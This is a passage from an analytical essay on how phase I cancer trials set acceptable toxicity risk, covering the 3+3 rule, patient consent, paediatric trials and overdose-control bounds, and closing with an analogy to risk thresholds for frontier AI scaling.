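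Extra doses lower the implicit target because each one gives the trial another chance to stop through bad luck. A dose with a true toxicity rate of 5 percent stops a trial 2.7 percent of the time, but if a trial began with ten such doses, it would have about a 24 percent chance of stopping at one of them. In simulations reported in *Phase I clinical trial designs* (Chen, 2009), the expected toxicity rate at the MTD fell steadily from about 30 percent with three dose levels towards zero as the number of levels grew without limit. Chen recommends using fewer than 20 levels.

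The starting dose can affect the result as much as the spacing between doses. Storer simulated the escalation-only rule on a shallow curve with closely spaced doses, all of which carried some risk. When trials started at the lowest dose, the middle half of them stopped at doses with true toxicity rates between 15 and 27 percent. With the same curve and doses, starting at the seventh dose raised that range to between 27 and 38 percent.

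Low starting doses have little effect on the result if they are almost harmless. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues added three very low doses to the bottom of a ladder, and the escalation-only rule still selected the correct dose about 68 percent of the time. The trial took longer, though, with the median number of patients rising from 12 to 21, and the share who received less than the correct dose rose from 50 to 71 percent.

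The implicit target also depends on which dose the investigators call the MTD. Storer notes that some use the dose at which the trial stopped, and others use the next lower dose. In the five-dose example, using the stopping dose would raise the average true toxicity rate from about 20 percent to about 30 percent. The older European and Japanese use of "MTD" differs from the American one in the same way, and a reader who overlooks this could easily think that two trials of a drug had conflicting results.

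De-escalation has a smaller effect. If the investigators in the five-dose example require six patients at the dose they recommend, the average falls by one percentage point, to 18.7 percent. Treating the extra patients rules out some doses that passed only because none of the first three patients happened to have a toxic reaction, and their results can only lower the final dose.

Investigators choose the dose ladder for practical reasons, such as what the animal data suggest and how large a jump seems prudent. According to Hather and Mackey, many investigators are uncomfortable fixing the dose steps before anyone has taken the drug, so they fix only the first dose and choose the rest based on the toxicity they see. In such a trial, the implicit target isn't settled when the first patient enters.

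### Why the published figures differ

Published figures for the toxicity rate that the 3+3 rule targets range from 16 to 33 percent. Much of the disagreement arises because some figures describe the counts in a trial and others describe the true risk.

According to Hather and Mackey, clinicians generally believe that the 3+3 rule finds a dose at which between 17 and 33 percent of patients (one in six to two in six) have a DLT. With de-escalation, at most one in six patients had a DLT at the recommended dose, and at least a third had one at the next dose up.

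Hather and Mackey show that the belief has a sound basis in the trial's own data. They smooth the observed DLT rates so that they never fall as the dose rises, a method called isotonic regression, and then choose the highest dose whose smoothed rate does not exceed a target. For any target from 17 percent up to, but not including, 33 percent, this method selects the same dose as the 3+3 rule.

But six patients are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If a dose causes a DLT in 40 percent of patients, there is still a 23 percent chance that at most one of six will have one. The range of 17 to 33 percent therefore describes the observed results that lead to a recommendation, and the true rate at the recommended dose can lie well outside it.

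Thall and colleagues write that most versions of the rule implicitly target "either 16% or 33%". These look like the same two fractions, and there are probably two because some versions accept one DLT in six patients and others accept two. In their 2022 commentary on underdosing, Frankel and colleagues give a range of 0 to 16.7 percent for the DLT rate actually seen at the MTD, which correctly describes zero or one in six. This range slightly understates the dose's toxicity, because investigators chose the dose partly for having few DLTs, and the next patients to take it will tend to have more.

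To calculate the true toxicity rate at the doses the rule selects, statisticians have to assume a dose-toxicity curve. They then average the true rates on that curve, weighted by how often the rule selects each dose, as in the two ladders above. Exact formulas exist for both versions of the rule, so simulation isn't necessary. Hather and Mackey report that Lin and Shih, who published such formulas in 2001, found implicit targets of 19 to 29 percent on three very different curves. Hather and Mackey also attribute a range of 20 to 25 percent to Storer's 2001 paper, *An evaluation of phase I clinical trial designs in the continuous dose–response setting*, which used simulation to compare two traditional designs with newer ones.

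Ananthakrishnan and colleagues quote 17 to 26 percent and 20 to 25 percent for the escalation-only version. For the version with de-escalation they calculated about 17 percent themselves, by averaging over three curves. A reader could easily conclude that de-escalation lowers the implicit target by as much as nine points, but most of that gap comes from the curves. All three give the third dose a true rate of 20 percent, yet they differ in how steeply risk rises around it:

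| Curve | True DLT rates at the first five doses | Average true rate at the selected dose, escalation only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1, 4, 20, 71, 97% | 16% |
| Log-logistic | 1, 6, 20, 42, 64% | 20% |
| Linear | 1, 9, 20, 34, 50% | 20% |

The formula for moving up gives these averages, and their mean is just under 19 percent. De-escalation therefore accounts for only one or two points of the difference. On the logistic curve, the average is low because when the rule misses the middle dose, it has almost no other dose to choose with a toxicity rate between 4 and 71 percent. It nearly always picks too low a dose, because a 71 percent toxicity rate is hard to overlook even with three patients.

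Real trials are harder to interpret, because nobody knows the true rates. Hather and Mackey cite a review by Smith and colleagues as evidence that 22 trials had targeted rates of 23 to 28 percent. That review, *Design and results of phase I cancer clinical trials* (1996), covers 23 trials at one cancer centre, all of which used the standard method. According to its abstract, the estimated chance of serious marrow suppression at the recommended dose ranged much more widely, from 23 to 66 percent, in trials where bone marrow damage limited the dose.

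Both ranges can be right only if they measure different things, for instance averages and individual trials. The wider range is more useful to a patient, because an average of 25 percent is little reassurance to someone in a later trial whose recommended dose carries a 66 percent risk.

The fairest short answer is probably the range that Rubinstein and Simon give. For a wide variety of curves, there is an 85 to 90 percent chance that the selected dose has a true DLT rate between about 10 and 45 percent. The five-dose ladder above fits this well, at 88 percent. The 3+3 rule is not much more precise than this range.

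### The worst case

Averages depend on the dose-toxicity curve, so Hather and Mackey studied the rule's worst case across all curves. They chose a toxicity rate *v* that someone would consider unsafe and looked for the curve on which the rule is most likely to recommend a dose with a rate of *v* or higher.

In the worst curve, all doses below some level are harmless, and all doses from that level on have a DLT rate of exactly *v*. The trial always reaches the first unsafe dose, because harmless doses can't make it stop. Among the rates that count as unsafe, *v* is the hardest to detect, because higher rates would make the trial more likely to stop and turn back.

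In the escalation-only version, the trial then recommends an unsafe dose whenever it gets past the first one. The worst-case probability is simply the chance of moving up from the earlier table. De-escalation complicates matters, because a trial that climbs too far may come back. Write *e* for the chance of moving up from a dose with rate *v*, *q* for 1 − *v*, and *t* for the chance of two or more DLTs in three patients, which is 3*v*²*q* + *v*³. Hather and Mackey's formula is then

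worst-case chance = 1 − (1 − *e*) / (1 − *q*³*t*).

The term 1 − *e* is the chance of stopping at the first unsafe dose. The denominator adds the trials that climb further and then come all the way back down to a safe dose. A trial comes back down past an unsafe dose only if none of the first three patients at that dose had a DLT on the way up, and two or more of the next three did on the way down. If the trial had instead moved up after one DLT in six patients, the dose would already have its six patients, and the investigators would accept it on the way down.

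| Rate considered unsafe (*v*) | Worst-case chance, with de-escalation | Worst-case chance, escalation only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 71% |
| 25% | 57% | 60% |
| 30% | 45% | 49% |
| One third | 38% | 43% |
| 40% | 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 12% | 17% |

Whether 57 percent is alarming depends on the drug. Many trials with an explicit target aim for a toxicity rate of 25 percent, so a dose with that rate would be a success for them. Hather and Mackey have in mind a drug whose biology suggests that its side effects could be severe, and for such a drug 25 percent might be too high. For late-stage cancer, they suggest 35 percent could be a more sensible limit. Real drugs are also unlikely to go from no risk to 25 percent in one step and then stay there at every higher dose.

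More troublingly, an average shows little of this. On the worst curve for 25 percent, the rule recommends a dose with a 25 percent toxicity rate 57 percent of the time and a harmless dose the rest of the time. The average toxicity rate of the recommended doses is 14 percent, lower than any published average. Someone who considers a 25 percent rate unsafe but judges the rule by its implicit target would think it especially cautious here, even though it recommends a dose with that rate more than half the time.

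The worst-case chance depends on the counting rule. Hather and Mackey studied a faster design that treats one patient per cohort until the first DLT and then follows the 3+3 rule. Its worst-case chance for a 25 percent rate is 74 percent. Using cohorts of four instead of three, with the same DLT counts, lowers the worst-case chance but makes the trial more likely to end on a dose too weak to help.

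### The case for a rule without a target

Supporters of the 3+3 rule can reply that much of this analysis judges the rule by the wrong goal. In their commentary, Frankel and colleagues describe it as a way to explore rising doses within limits on the risk to patients. On this view, the rule is meant to stop a trial before too many people get hurt. It was never meant to estimate the dose with a 20 or 25 percent DLT rate, so estimating that dose badly is not a flaw.

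The 3+3 rule avoids very toxic doses reasonably well. The chance of moving up from a dose that harms 60 percent of patients is only about 8 percent, and because the trial climbs one dose at a time, it usually stops well before reaching such a dose. The rule needs no statistical model, and any clinic can apply it. Hather and Mackey acknowledge its flaws but think it has "served drug development relatively well". They add that investigators now commonly treat another 12 to 18 patients at the MTD before planning the next trial. This gives investigators a chance to notice a badly chosen MTD, although Hather and Mackey knew of no study of how well it works.

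The reply is fair, since a trial team can want a limit without wanting an estimate. But any stopping rule implies a risk level, whether or not anyone writes it down. Stopping at two DLTs in six patients is stricter than stopping at three and laxer than stopping at one, and the choice determines how often a trial will go past a dose that harms 40 percent of patients. With the 3+3 rule, that happens 31 percent of the time.

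Hather and Mackey took a design by Ji, Li and Bekele that requires an explicit target, set the target at 17 percent, and adjusted its other settings. The resulting table of when to raise, keep or lower the dose was identical to that of the 3+3 rule. An investigator who follows the 3+3 rule therefore treats patients exactly as one who stated a 17 percent target and chose those settings would. Other nearby targets gave the same table, so this doesn't prove that 17 percent is the rule's real target, but it does make it hard to argue that only one of the two investigators has taken a position on risk.

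The limit that protects patients also leaves many of them with too low a dose. In the simulations by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, about half of the patients in 3+3 trials received less than the correct dose, on all three curves. In the actual trials covered by the 1996 review, 35 percent of 610 patients either received less than half of the dose that their trial finally recommended or were in a trial that recommended no dose. Only 3 percent of all the patients responded to treatment. Most drugs in early trials don't work at any dose, so low doses explain only part of the low response rate.

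Trial teams that prefer a simple counting rule can choose one whose counts match their target toxicity rate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues tested this on their linear curve. When the correct dose had a toxicity rate near 10 percent, the 3+3 rule selected it 27 percent of the time, while a rule with cohorts of five, built for targets of 10 to 15 percent, selected it about 43 percent of the time. When the correct dose had a rate near 33 percent, rules built for higher targets selected it about 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 31 percent for the 3+3 rule and its close relatives. The choice between a counting rule and a statistical model is therefore separate from the choice of a risk level, and the simplicity of the 3+3 rule does not justify its particular counts.

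### What the rule assumes about deaths

We can't calculate how many patients a trial is likely to kill from its implicit target alone, even if that target is correct. Norris (2020), in *What Were They Thinking?*, tries to infer this number from the trial's design. Investigators who run a trial affirm that they expect it to be reasonably safe. Norris works out what must be true of the drug and the patients for that expectation to be correct in a 3+3 trial.

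The calculation is exact because a 3+3 trial can unfold in only so many ways. With five doses and de-escalation there are 1,162 possible sequences of results, and a computer can list them all and give each its probability. To get from DLTs to deaths, Norris assumes that a fixed multiple of a patient's personal limit for a DLT would kill them. Three quantities then matter most:

- how far apart the doses are;
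- how much the personal limits differ between patients;
- how much more of the drug it takes to make a given patient's toxicity one grade worse.

Norris measures all three on a logarithmic scale, where doubling a dose always counts as the same distance. As a rough guide, the chance of a death in a trial with four to six doses stays below 10 percent if patients' limits differ by less than one dose step and it takes more than one dose step to worsen toxicity by one grade. The range of doses must also include the typical patient's limit.

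If each dose is double the one before, for instance, the limit for a patient one standard deviation below typical must still be more than half the typical limit. It must also take more than a doubling of the dose to turn a patient's grade 3 reaction into a grade 4 one. Only some drugs meet these conditions. When patients' limits differ by about as much as the gap between a tolerable dose and a fatal one, no single dose can be both safe and effective for most of them.

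Dose spacing also involves a compromise. If the steps are small, differences between the enrolled patients will obscure the difference between one dose and the next, so investigators learn little from each escalation. Larger steps make the effect of dose clearer, but a single escalation can take a sensitive patient from a tolerable dose to a fatal one. Norris would have regulators and ethics committees ask the sponsor how much it thinks patients differ, and whether the proposed dose steps are safe if that is true.

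## What makes this risk acceptable to the patients who bear it?

In completed trials, the average DLT rate is lower than the usual targets. Iasonos and O'Quigley (2014), in *Adaptive dose-finding studies*, reviewed 53 cancer trials that used the CRM or a closely related design, and found an average DLT rate of 18 percent. The average is low partly because many patients take doses below the MTD while the trial is still escalating. Only 39 percent of patients received the MTD. At doses above the MTD, the average DLT rate was 36 percent, so a patient's risk depended a lot on which dose the trial had reached when they joined.

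Deaths from the treatment are rare. *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analysed 465 trials with 13,847 patients, which the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 2000 and 2019. Investigators judged that the treatment had at least possibly caused 93 deaths. That is 0.7 percent of patients, or one death for every five trials, and the rate did not change over the two decades. Eight percent of patients died of any cause while on a trial, usually because their cancer progressed. Sicker patients also ran a higher risk from the treatment. Among those with low levels of albumin, a blood protein that often falls in serious illness, 1.3 percent had a treatment-related death, compared with 0.5 percent of those with higher levels.

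Over the same period the response rate, meaning the share of patients whose tumours shrank substantially or disappeared, nearly doubled, from 9.6 percent in 2000–05 to 18 percent in 2013–19. It averaged 12.2 percent over all the years. These figures probably overstate the response rate in a typical first trial of a new drug. Chihara and colleagues had response data for only two thirds of the patients, and if nobody in the other third responded, the average falls to 8.2 percent. Most of the trials also tested combinations, many of which included drugs already on the market. The response rate was 15.8 percent in combination trials and 3.5 percent in trials of a single drug.

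Other figures for adults are similar. In *Trends in Grade 5 Toxicity and Response Rates in Phase I Trials*, The ASCO Post reports the same pattern of few deaths and rising response rates in 161 trials for blood cancers. *Recruitment outcomes and toxicity trends in phase I oncology* covers 209 patients treated at one hospital between 2013 and 2018, nearly all in trials of newer kinds of drugs. One died from the treatment. Among the patients whose response doctors could assess, about 22 percent responded.

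### Six conditions

A one-in-four chance of a severe reaction would be indefensible in a trial of a hay fever pill, but it can be defensible in a phase I cancer trial because the patients consent, may benefit, and have few alternatives. They can also stop treatment, and the harm is usually treatable and doesn't extend to other people. When some of these conditions fail, the others have to justify more of the risk, and they are sometimes not enough.

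Patients consent with less information than the length of the consent forms suggests. In a podcast from the Journal of Clinical Oncology (2023), Paul Frankel, the statistician who led the survey of oncologists, said that the forms he and his co-authors see do not initially disclose the target toxicity rate. Patients read a list of possible side effects but don't learn that the investigators are looking for a dose that will seriously harm a quarter of them. In *Informed Consent for Phase I Oncology Trials*, Malik and Mejia (2014) reviewed 54 forms at one cancer centre and found that their median length was 20 pages and that all of them mentioned the possibility of death.

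The missing information would fit in one sentence. Relias Media's *Lack of Transparency on Informed Consent Documents Complicates Oncology Trials* gives Frankel's suggested wording for a 25 percent target, which is that researchers are looking for the dose at which one in four patients is expected to have a particularly concerning severe reaction within 28 days. There seems to be no good argument against including it, since patients who would refuse to join after reading it had not really agreed to the risk before.

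Most patients join phase I trials because they hope to benefit, and many overestimate their chances. Dolly, Kalaitzaki and colleagues (2016), in *A study of motivations and expectations of patients*, gave questionnaires to people attending a British phase I clinic for the first time. Before seeing the doctor, 43 percent expected their tumour to shrink, and afterwards 47 percent did. Typical response rates in such trials are 4 to 20 percent. After the consultation, 14 percent expected the trial to cure them and another 37 percent didn't know whether it would. Only 7 percent expected severe side effects.

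Some of these answers may express hope rather than a forecast. The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials* describes the work of Kevin Weinfurt, who has studied whether patients' answers change with the wording of the question. He suggests that doctors help patients plan for every outcome instead of talking them out of a positive attitude. That is sensible advice, but the ethical question is whether these patients would still join if they believed the real odds. Some surely would. The others bear the risk without a realistic prospect of the benefit they expected and without having given properly informed consent.

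Most people in these trials have few alternatives left. *Clinical outcome and prognostic factors for Asian patients* followed 414 phase I patients at one centre. Their median survival was about ten months, and 17 percent died within 90 days. A severe reaction that lasts two weeks is a serious harm to someone with ten months to live, but so is losing a chance to live longer. In the British clinic, 56 percent of patients who answered the question gave the lack of other treatments the highest possible importance as a reason for considering a trial.

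Having no alternatives makes a risky option more attractive, but it also makes it harder to refuse. The bioethicist Steven Joffe, quoted in Relias Media, warns researchers against presenting the trial as the default and everything else as a fallback. For many patients with advanced cancer, care aimed only at their symptoms is a reasonable choice. Trials also take up time, which these patients have little of. The oncologist Naoko Takebe, who worked with Chihara on the study, told Reynolds in *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials* that some patients may prefer more time at home with their families to frequent safety checks. About half of the patients in the British clinic did not realise before their consultation that they would have to come in every week.

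Most of the harm is treatable. This is less true of DLTs than of side effects in general because, as Frankel and colleagues note, the usual definition excludes severe events that doctors can readily reverse. Patients may still find those events unacceptable. In *Phase I Dose-Escalation Trial of an Innovative Chemotherapy Regimen*, a 63-year-old woman with bowel cancer had severe diarrhoea that lasted less than three days with treatment, too short to count as a DLT under the protocol. She withdrew her consent and did not have the second cycle.

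Her right to stop limited her exposure to one cycle, but it couldn't undo a dose she had already taken. So the right to stop protects patients much better against harm that builds up slowly than against a sudden fatal reaction.

The last condition gets the least attention in this literature, probably because trials nearly always meet it. The patient who suffers a DLT is the one who signed the consent form, so investigators don't need permission from bystanders to raise the dose. The consent forms that Malik and Mejia reviewed show one exception. All of them warned of risks to women who are pregnant or breastfeeding, whose babies cannot consent. Families also carry a burden, but not the toxicity itself. This condition becomes a central problem for AI, where a failure could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

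### Healthy volunteers

In most fields of medicine, healthy volunteers take part in phase I trials. Cancer is an exception, according to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, because many cancer drugs are toxic and giving them to healthy people raises ethical concerns.

A healthy volunteer can meet four of the six conditions at least as well as a cancer patient. The volunteer can consent, probably with clearer judgment, and can stop. Harm from the same drug may be equally treatable, and it affects no one else. But the volunteer has no illness for the drug to treat and would stay healthy without it. Those two differences are enough to make a target of 25 percent unacceptable for volunteers. Consent alone therefore can't justify the target in cancer trials, and much of the justification comes from how badly off the patients already are.

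Mundy, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*, report a debate on whether the ethics requirements should be the same for both groups. Ayad Abdul-Ahad, who has spent decades in drug development, argued that people must weigh the risk against the alternatives patients actually have. He added that regular contact with doctors can improve a patient's quality of life even if the tumour doesn't shrink, and that most critics of these patients' decisions are healthy. Stephanie Ellis, who has chaired research ethics committees, objected mainly to information sheets too long and complicated for anyone to give informed consent. Both points can be right, because a desperate person can make a reasonable choice but needs to understand what the choice is.

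### Children

Children with cancer may have as much to gain as adults and as few alternatives, but they cannot consent. *Risk and benefit for targeted therapy agents in paediatric phase I trials* (Ostrowska, Strzebonska and Waligora, 2026) explains that someone else, usually a parent, consents for them, while the child agrees in a way suited to their age. Countries differ in how much risk they allow and how much potential benefit they require before a child may take part.

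The benefit varies widely with the type of cancer. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled 170 trials published between 2004 and 2015 and found response rates of 27.9 percent in blood cancers and 3.2 percent in solid tumours. Ostrowska and colleagues cite a fatal adverse event rate of about 2 percent from the same review. Treatment-related deaths were rarer in the National Cancer Institute's trials for solid tumours, with three among 1,169 patients under 18. Newer results are more encouraging. *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients* (2025) reports responses in 25 percent of 242 courses of trial treatment. Among children in their first trial, the rate was 54 percent for blood cancers and 19 percent for solid tumours outside the brain.

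Suppose two trials, one for leukaemia and one for solid tumours, both have a target toxicity rate of 20 percent. The stated risk is the same, but on these figures the children with leukaemia would have nearly three times the chance of a response. Parents in either trial need to know more than the target to decide whether to consent. Ostrowska and colleagues, who are preparing a new review of the balance of risk and benefit, also do not claim that a single number marks the ethical limit.

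Investigators can make up for some of the missing consent by being more careful. In the glioma trial, a simple calculation from the observed DLTs would have let Vairy and colleagues explore a higher dose further, but they stayed at the lower dose because their patients were children.

### What patients choose when they can

Adults usually get no say in their dose either, beyond agreeing to join. *Study of Cohort-Specific Consent and Patient Control in Phase I Cancer Trials* (Daugherty et al., 1998) describes an exception, a Chicago trial in which 29 people with advanced cancer chose their own doses of two chemotherapy drugs, vinorelbine and paclitaxel, within set limits. Each patient first heard how the earlier patients had fared. The trial moved up to an untested dose only when a patient chose it.

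Of the 29 patients, 76 percent chose their dose, with 28 percent taking the highest available and roughly half choosing a lower one. This is a small group at one hospital, but their choices are evidence against the idea that patients with advanced cancer all want as much drug as they can get, and equally against any claim that a single target fits everyone.

More than half of the patients surveyed felt at least somewhat comfortable about having the choice, but it did not measurably improve their understanding of the trial compared with similar patients in ordinary phase I trials. Some patients at the same centre had also been thinking about trial design. *Learning from Our Patients* (1997), by Daugherty and colleagues, includes George Zimmer's essay on changing phase I trials. Zimmer, an English professor, took part in the programme as a cancer patient.

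Letting patients pick their own doses could ruin the trial for everyone else. *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose* (Huson, 2012) tested this by simulating CRM trials with 20 patients, six doses and a target toxicity rate of 20 percent. In each simulation, a certain share of patients took the dose one level above the model's recommendation.

| Patients who go one dose higher | Patients with a toxic reaction | Patients treated below the MTD | Patients treated above the MTD | Trials that find the right MTD |
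|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 32.0% | 34.3% | 44.9% |
| Half | 27.8% | 21.2% | 51.3% | 44.5% |
| All | 34.0% | 10.7% | 67.6% | 42.6% |

The trials found the right dose about equally often, and the patients who stuck with the recommended dose were no worse off. Huson concludes that trials could offer this choice, and that respect for patients' autonomy might be reason enough to do so. Huson emphasises that fewer patients receive too little of the drug, but the trade is less attractive than that suggests. When everyone goes one dose higher, two thirds of patients receive a dose above the MTD (the share left after subtracting the other two groups).

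Still, it is easy to understand why patients want a higher dose. Huson retells the case of a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctors offered her the first place in a phase I trial. When she learned that the starting dose was probably too low to help, she asked whether she could wait and join later.

### How a target follows from values

The woman with ovarian cancer and the patients in Chicago were weighing a better chance that the drug works against a higher risk of a DLT. If we know how much added risk a patient would accept for a given increase in that chance, we can calculate a target toxicity rate.

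Let *b*(*d*) be the chance of a response at dose *d*, and let *t*(*d*) be the DLT rate. Count a response as worth 1 and a DLT as a loss of *L*. If *L* is 0.25, the patient considers one response worth four DLTs. The value of a dose is then

*b*(*d*) − *L* × *t*(*d*).

As the dose rises, both terms grow. If each further increase in dose adds less benefit for every additional DLT, the best dose is the one at which the added benefit just equals the added expected loss:

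*b*′(*d*) = *L* × *t*′(*d*),

where the prime marks stand for how fast each quantity rises with the dose. The acceptable toxicity rate is whatever *t* happens to be at that dose. It is a result of the calculation, not an input.

This illustrative example combines the DLT rates of the four-dose trial described at the beginning with invented response rates. The last three columns give each dose's value, in percentage points, for patients who mind a DLT to different degrees.

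| Dose | DLT rate | Response rate | Value if *L* = 0.1 | Value if *L* = 0.25 | Value if *L* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 6% | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 17% | 12% | 10.3 | 7.8 | **3.5** |
| 3 | 28% | 17% | 14.2 | **10.0** | 3.0 |
| 4 | 44% | 20% | **15.6** | 9.0 | −2.0 |

A patient who would accept ten DLTs for one response should take dose 4, which has a DLT rate of 44 percent. A patient who would accept only four should take dose 3, and one who would accept only two should take dose 2. A patient who considers a DLT as bad as a response is good should stay out of the trial, because every dose has a negative value for that patient.

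The calculation also works in reverse, from a chosen target to the values of *L* it implies. Dose 3 is the best choice for any *L* between about 0.19 and 0.45. A 30 percent target leads to dose 3 for this drug, so a team that sets it is treating its patients as if they would accept between two and five DLTs for one more response. Patients and ethics committees could debate that exchange rate much more usefully than whether 30 percent sounds high.

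The added benefit of a higher dose matters as much as how bad a DLT is. If the response rate in the example levelled off at dose 2, no patient who minds DLTs would have a reason to go higher. The overall level of benefit does not affect the choice between doses. If the drug helped an extra 30 percent of patients at every dose, many more people would have a reason to join the trial, but the case for choosing a higher dose would be no stronger.

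In a real trial, investigators don't know the response curve, and with 25 patients they will not learn much about it. DLTs also range in severity from a rash to a death. *Bayesian adaptive dose finding based on efficacy and toxicity* reviews designs that deal with part of the problem. Investigators ask in advance which combinations of benefit and toxicity would be equally acceptable, then use the answers to choose doses as data on both come in. Some designs also adjust the dose to the individual patient.

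### Whether the benefit is large enough to count

All of this assumes that phase I trials offer patients a benefit worth weighing against the risk. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the main professional body for US cancer doctors, says they do, but the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman has disputed this for years.

*Reaffirming and Clarifying the American Society of Clinical Oncology's Policy Statement* (Weber, Levit and colleagues, 2016), ASCO's reply to Kimmelman, argues that early trials should fairly be compared with what these patients would otherwise get, usually symptom care or a drug with little evidence behind it, while the cancer advances. It also cites immunotherapies such as pembrolizumab, whose early trials clearly helped patients and in some cases grew into the studies that won approval. Choosing patients by the biology of their tumours can raise the odds of benefit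 further.

Kimmelman and his co-authors instead measure benefit by the share of patients who receive, at the right dose, a drug that regulators later approve for their cancer. *Proportion of patients in phase 2 oncology trials receiving treatments* (Ouimet, Fodor and colleagues, 2025) puts that share at 16.2 percent in a sample of 400 phase II trials and expanded phase I cohorts. An earlier estimate for phase I was 1.2 percent, or one patient in 83. Kimmelman's group concludes that giving the drug in a phase I trial should generally count as a research procedure. Researchers would then have to justify the risk by the knowledge gained, keep patients' exposure to a minimum, and explain that direct benefit is unlikely.

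The gap between 1.2 percent and a 12 percent response rate is smaller than it looks. A tumour can shrink on a drug that later fails, and patients who join early may get a good drug at too low a dose, which the stricter 1.2 percent measure counts as no benefit. But some patients get nothing from a drug that later wins approval. Neither figure measures how likely a patient is to live longer. Weber and colleagues reply that US regulators accept response rates as reasonably likely to predict real benefit, while Ouimet and colleagues consider the link between response and survival weak.

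ASCO's argument about alternatives is strong, but its immunotherapy examples are weaker because they are among the field's greatest successes, and a patient deciding whether to join a trial can't know that the drug will be one of them. Weber and colleagues also mention that about two thirds of phase I drugs advance to phase II, but Ouimet and colleagues note that only 7 to 11 percent of cancer drugs that enter phase II are eventually approved.

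What makes the risk acceptable probably differs by trial. In combination trials, the response rate is 15.8 percent. With a DLT rate around 18 percent, that means roughly one response for each DLT, which should count as some benefit. In single-drug trials, only 3.5 percent of patients respond, so the same DLT rate means about five DLTs for each response. These ratios are rough because the rates come from different sets of trials. A well-informed patient could still accept five DLTs for each response, or could join mainly to help others. In the British clinic, 38 percent of those who answered rated helping others as a top reason. But the less a patient stands to gain, the more the justification depends on consent, and many consent forms leave out the target toxicity rate.

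## Which of a trial's numbers corresponds to the risk of crossing an AI threshold?

The closest match is the overdose bound, the highest probability a trial tolerates that the next dose lies above the MTD. The target toxicity rate is better known, but it measures a patient's risk of serious harm at a given dose. Even if cancer patients accept a 25 percent risk of such harm, it doesn't follow that an AI developer may accept a similar risk that its next model crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

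A target toxicity rate of 25 percent is the share of patients expected to be harmed at the chosen dose, so investigators expect to see the harm repeatedly. A scaling step produces one model, which either has the dangerous ability or doesn't. If the developer puts the chance of crossing the threshold at 25 percent, that figure expresses uncertainty about that one model. It corresponds to the investigators' estimate of the chance that the next dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose.

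The target toxicity rate corresponds to a risk threshold in AI, not to the risk of crossing a capability threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds. Similarly, the target toxicity rate that trial investigators choose determines which dose is the MTD.

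### How a trial limits the chance of an overdose

The design that Babb, Rogatko and Zacks built around an overdose bound is called escalation with overdose control. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) describes how it worked in a trial of the cancer drug R115777. The investigators were looking for the MTD, defined as the dose with a DLT rate of one third. They assumed it lay between 60 and 600 mg per square metre and initially considered every dose in that range equally likely.

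In this design the first patient receives the lowest dose. After each result the statisticians recalculate how likely each dose is to be the MTD, and the next patient receives the dose whose probability of exceeding the MTD equals the bound. The R115777 trial started with a bound of 30 percent. If the first patient has no DLT, all doses are still equally likely, so the second patient receives the dose 30 percent of the way up the range, which is 222 mg. By the time 33 patients had taken the drug, the investigators had raised the bound to 50 percent without changing the target of one third, and the formula gave 328 mg for the next patient.

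The jump from 60 to 222 mg shows that a bound on probability does not by itself keep the steps small. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, note that clinicians may find the second dose too high, so some trials start with a stricter bound and relax it later.

Investigators can go no higher than the highest dose whose chance of being an overdose stays within a set bound. That bound is commonly 25 percent, as in the ceritinib trial, *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437* (Yan, Cruz-Correa and colleagues, 2026), and *A Phase Ib, open-label, dose-finding study of alpelisib in combination with paclitaxel*. The alpelisib trial defined an overdose as a true DLT rate above 35 percent. *Magnetic resonance guided adaptive stereotactic body radiotherapy for lung tumors* has the same 35 percent limit but allows a 33.3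 percent chance of exceeding it.

An overdose bound can stop a trial from raising the dose even if no patient has been harmed. Frankel and colleagues discuss a hypothetical trial in which three patients each took 10, 25, 50 and 100 mg without a single DLT, yet the bound ruled out 200 mg. They suspect the step was too large, since trials rarely double the dose that late, and ask whether the bound would have allowed 140 mg.

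### What a bound of 25 percent implies

The bound follows from how much worse it is to give a patient too much of the drug than too little. If each milligram above the MTD counts as a loss of 1 − *a* and each milligram below it as a loss of *a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1, then overdosing is (1 − *a*)/*a* times as bad as underdosing by the same amount.

Now let *P* be the probability that a dose already lies above the MTD, and raise that dose by one milligram. The expected loss from overdosing grows by (1 − *a*)*P*, and the expected loss from underdosing shrinks by *a*(1 − *P*). The best dose is the one at which the two are equal:

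(1 − *a*)*P* = *a*(1 − *P*), which gives *P* = *a*.

So the bound is *a* itself. If overdosing is *k* times as bad as underdosing, the bound is 1/(1 + *k*).

| How much worse overdosing is | Overdose bound |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 2 times | 33.3% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 1,000,000 times | about 1 in a million |

A trial with a bound of 25 percent thus treats an overdose as three times as bad as an underdose of the same size. That ratio is plausible when most of the harm is treatable and too low a dose may deprive a dying patient of the chance of a response.

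The formula compares distances in milligrams, but equal distances can involve very unequal harm. A dose that is 50 mg too high may injure most patients if toxicity rises steeply with dose, but may hardly matter if it rises slowly. *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2011) describes an alternative that measures how far the DLT rate, rather than the dose, is from its target.

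AI capability has no agreed unit like the milligram, but the formula also works for an all-or-nothing event. Suppose a scaling step brings a benefit *B* if it stays below the threshold and a loss of *k* × *B* if it crosses without adequate safeguards. With a probability *p* of such a crossing, the step is worth taking only if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *k* × *B*, which means *p* < 1/(1 + *k*).

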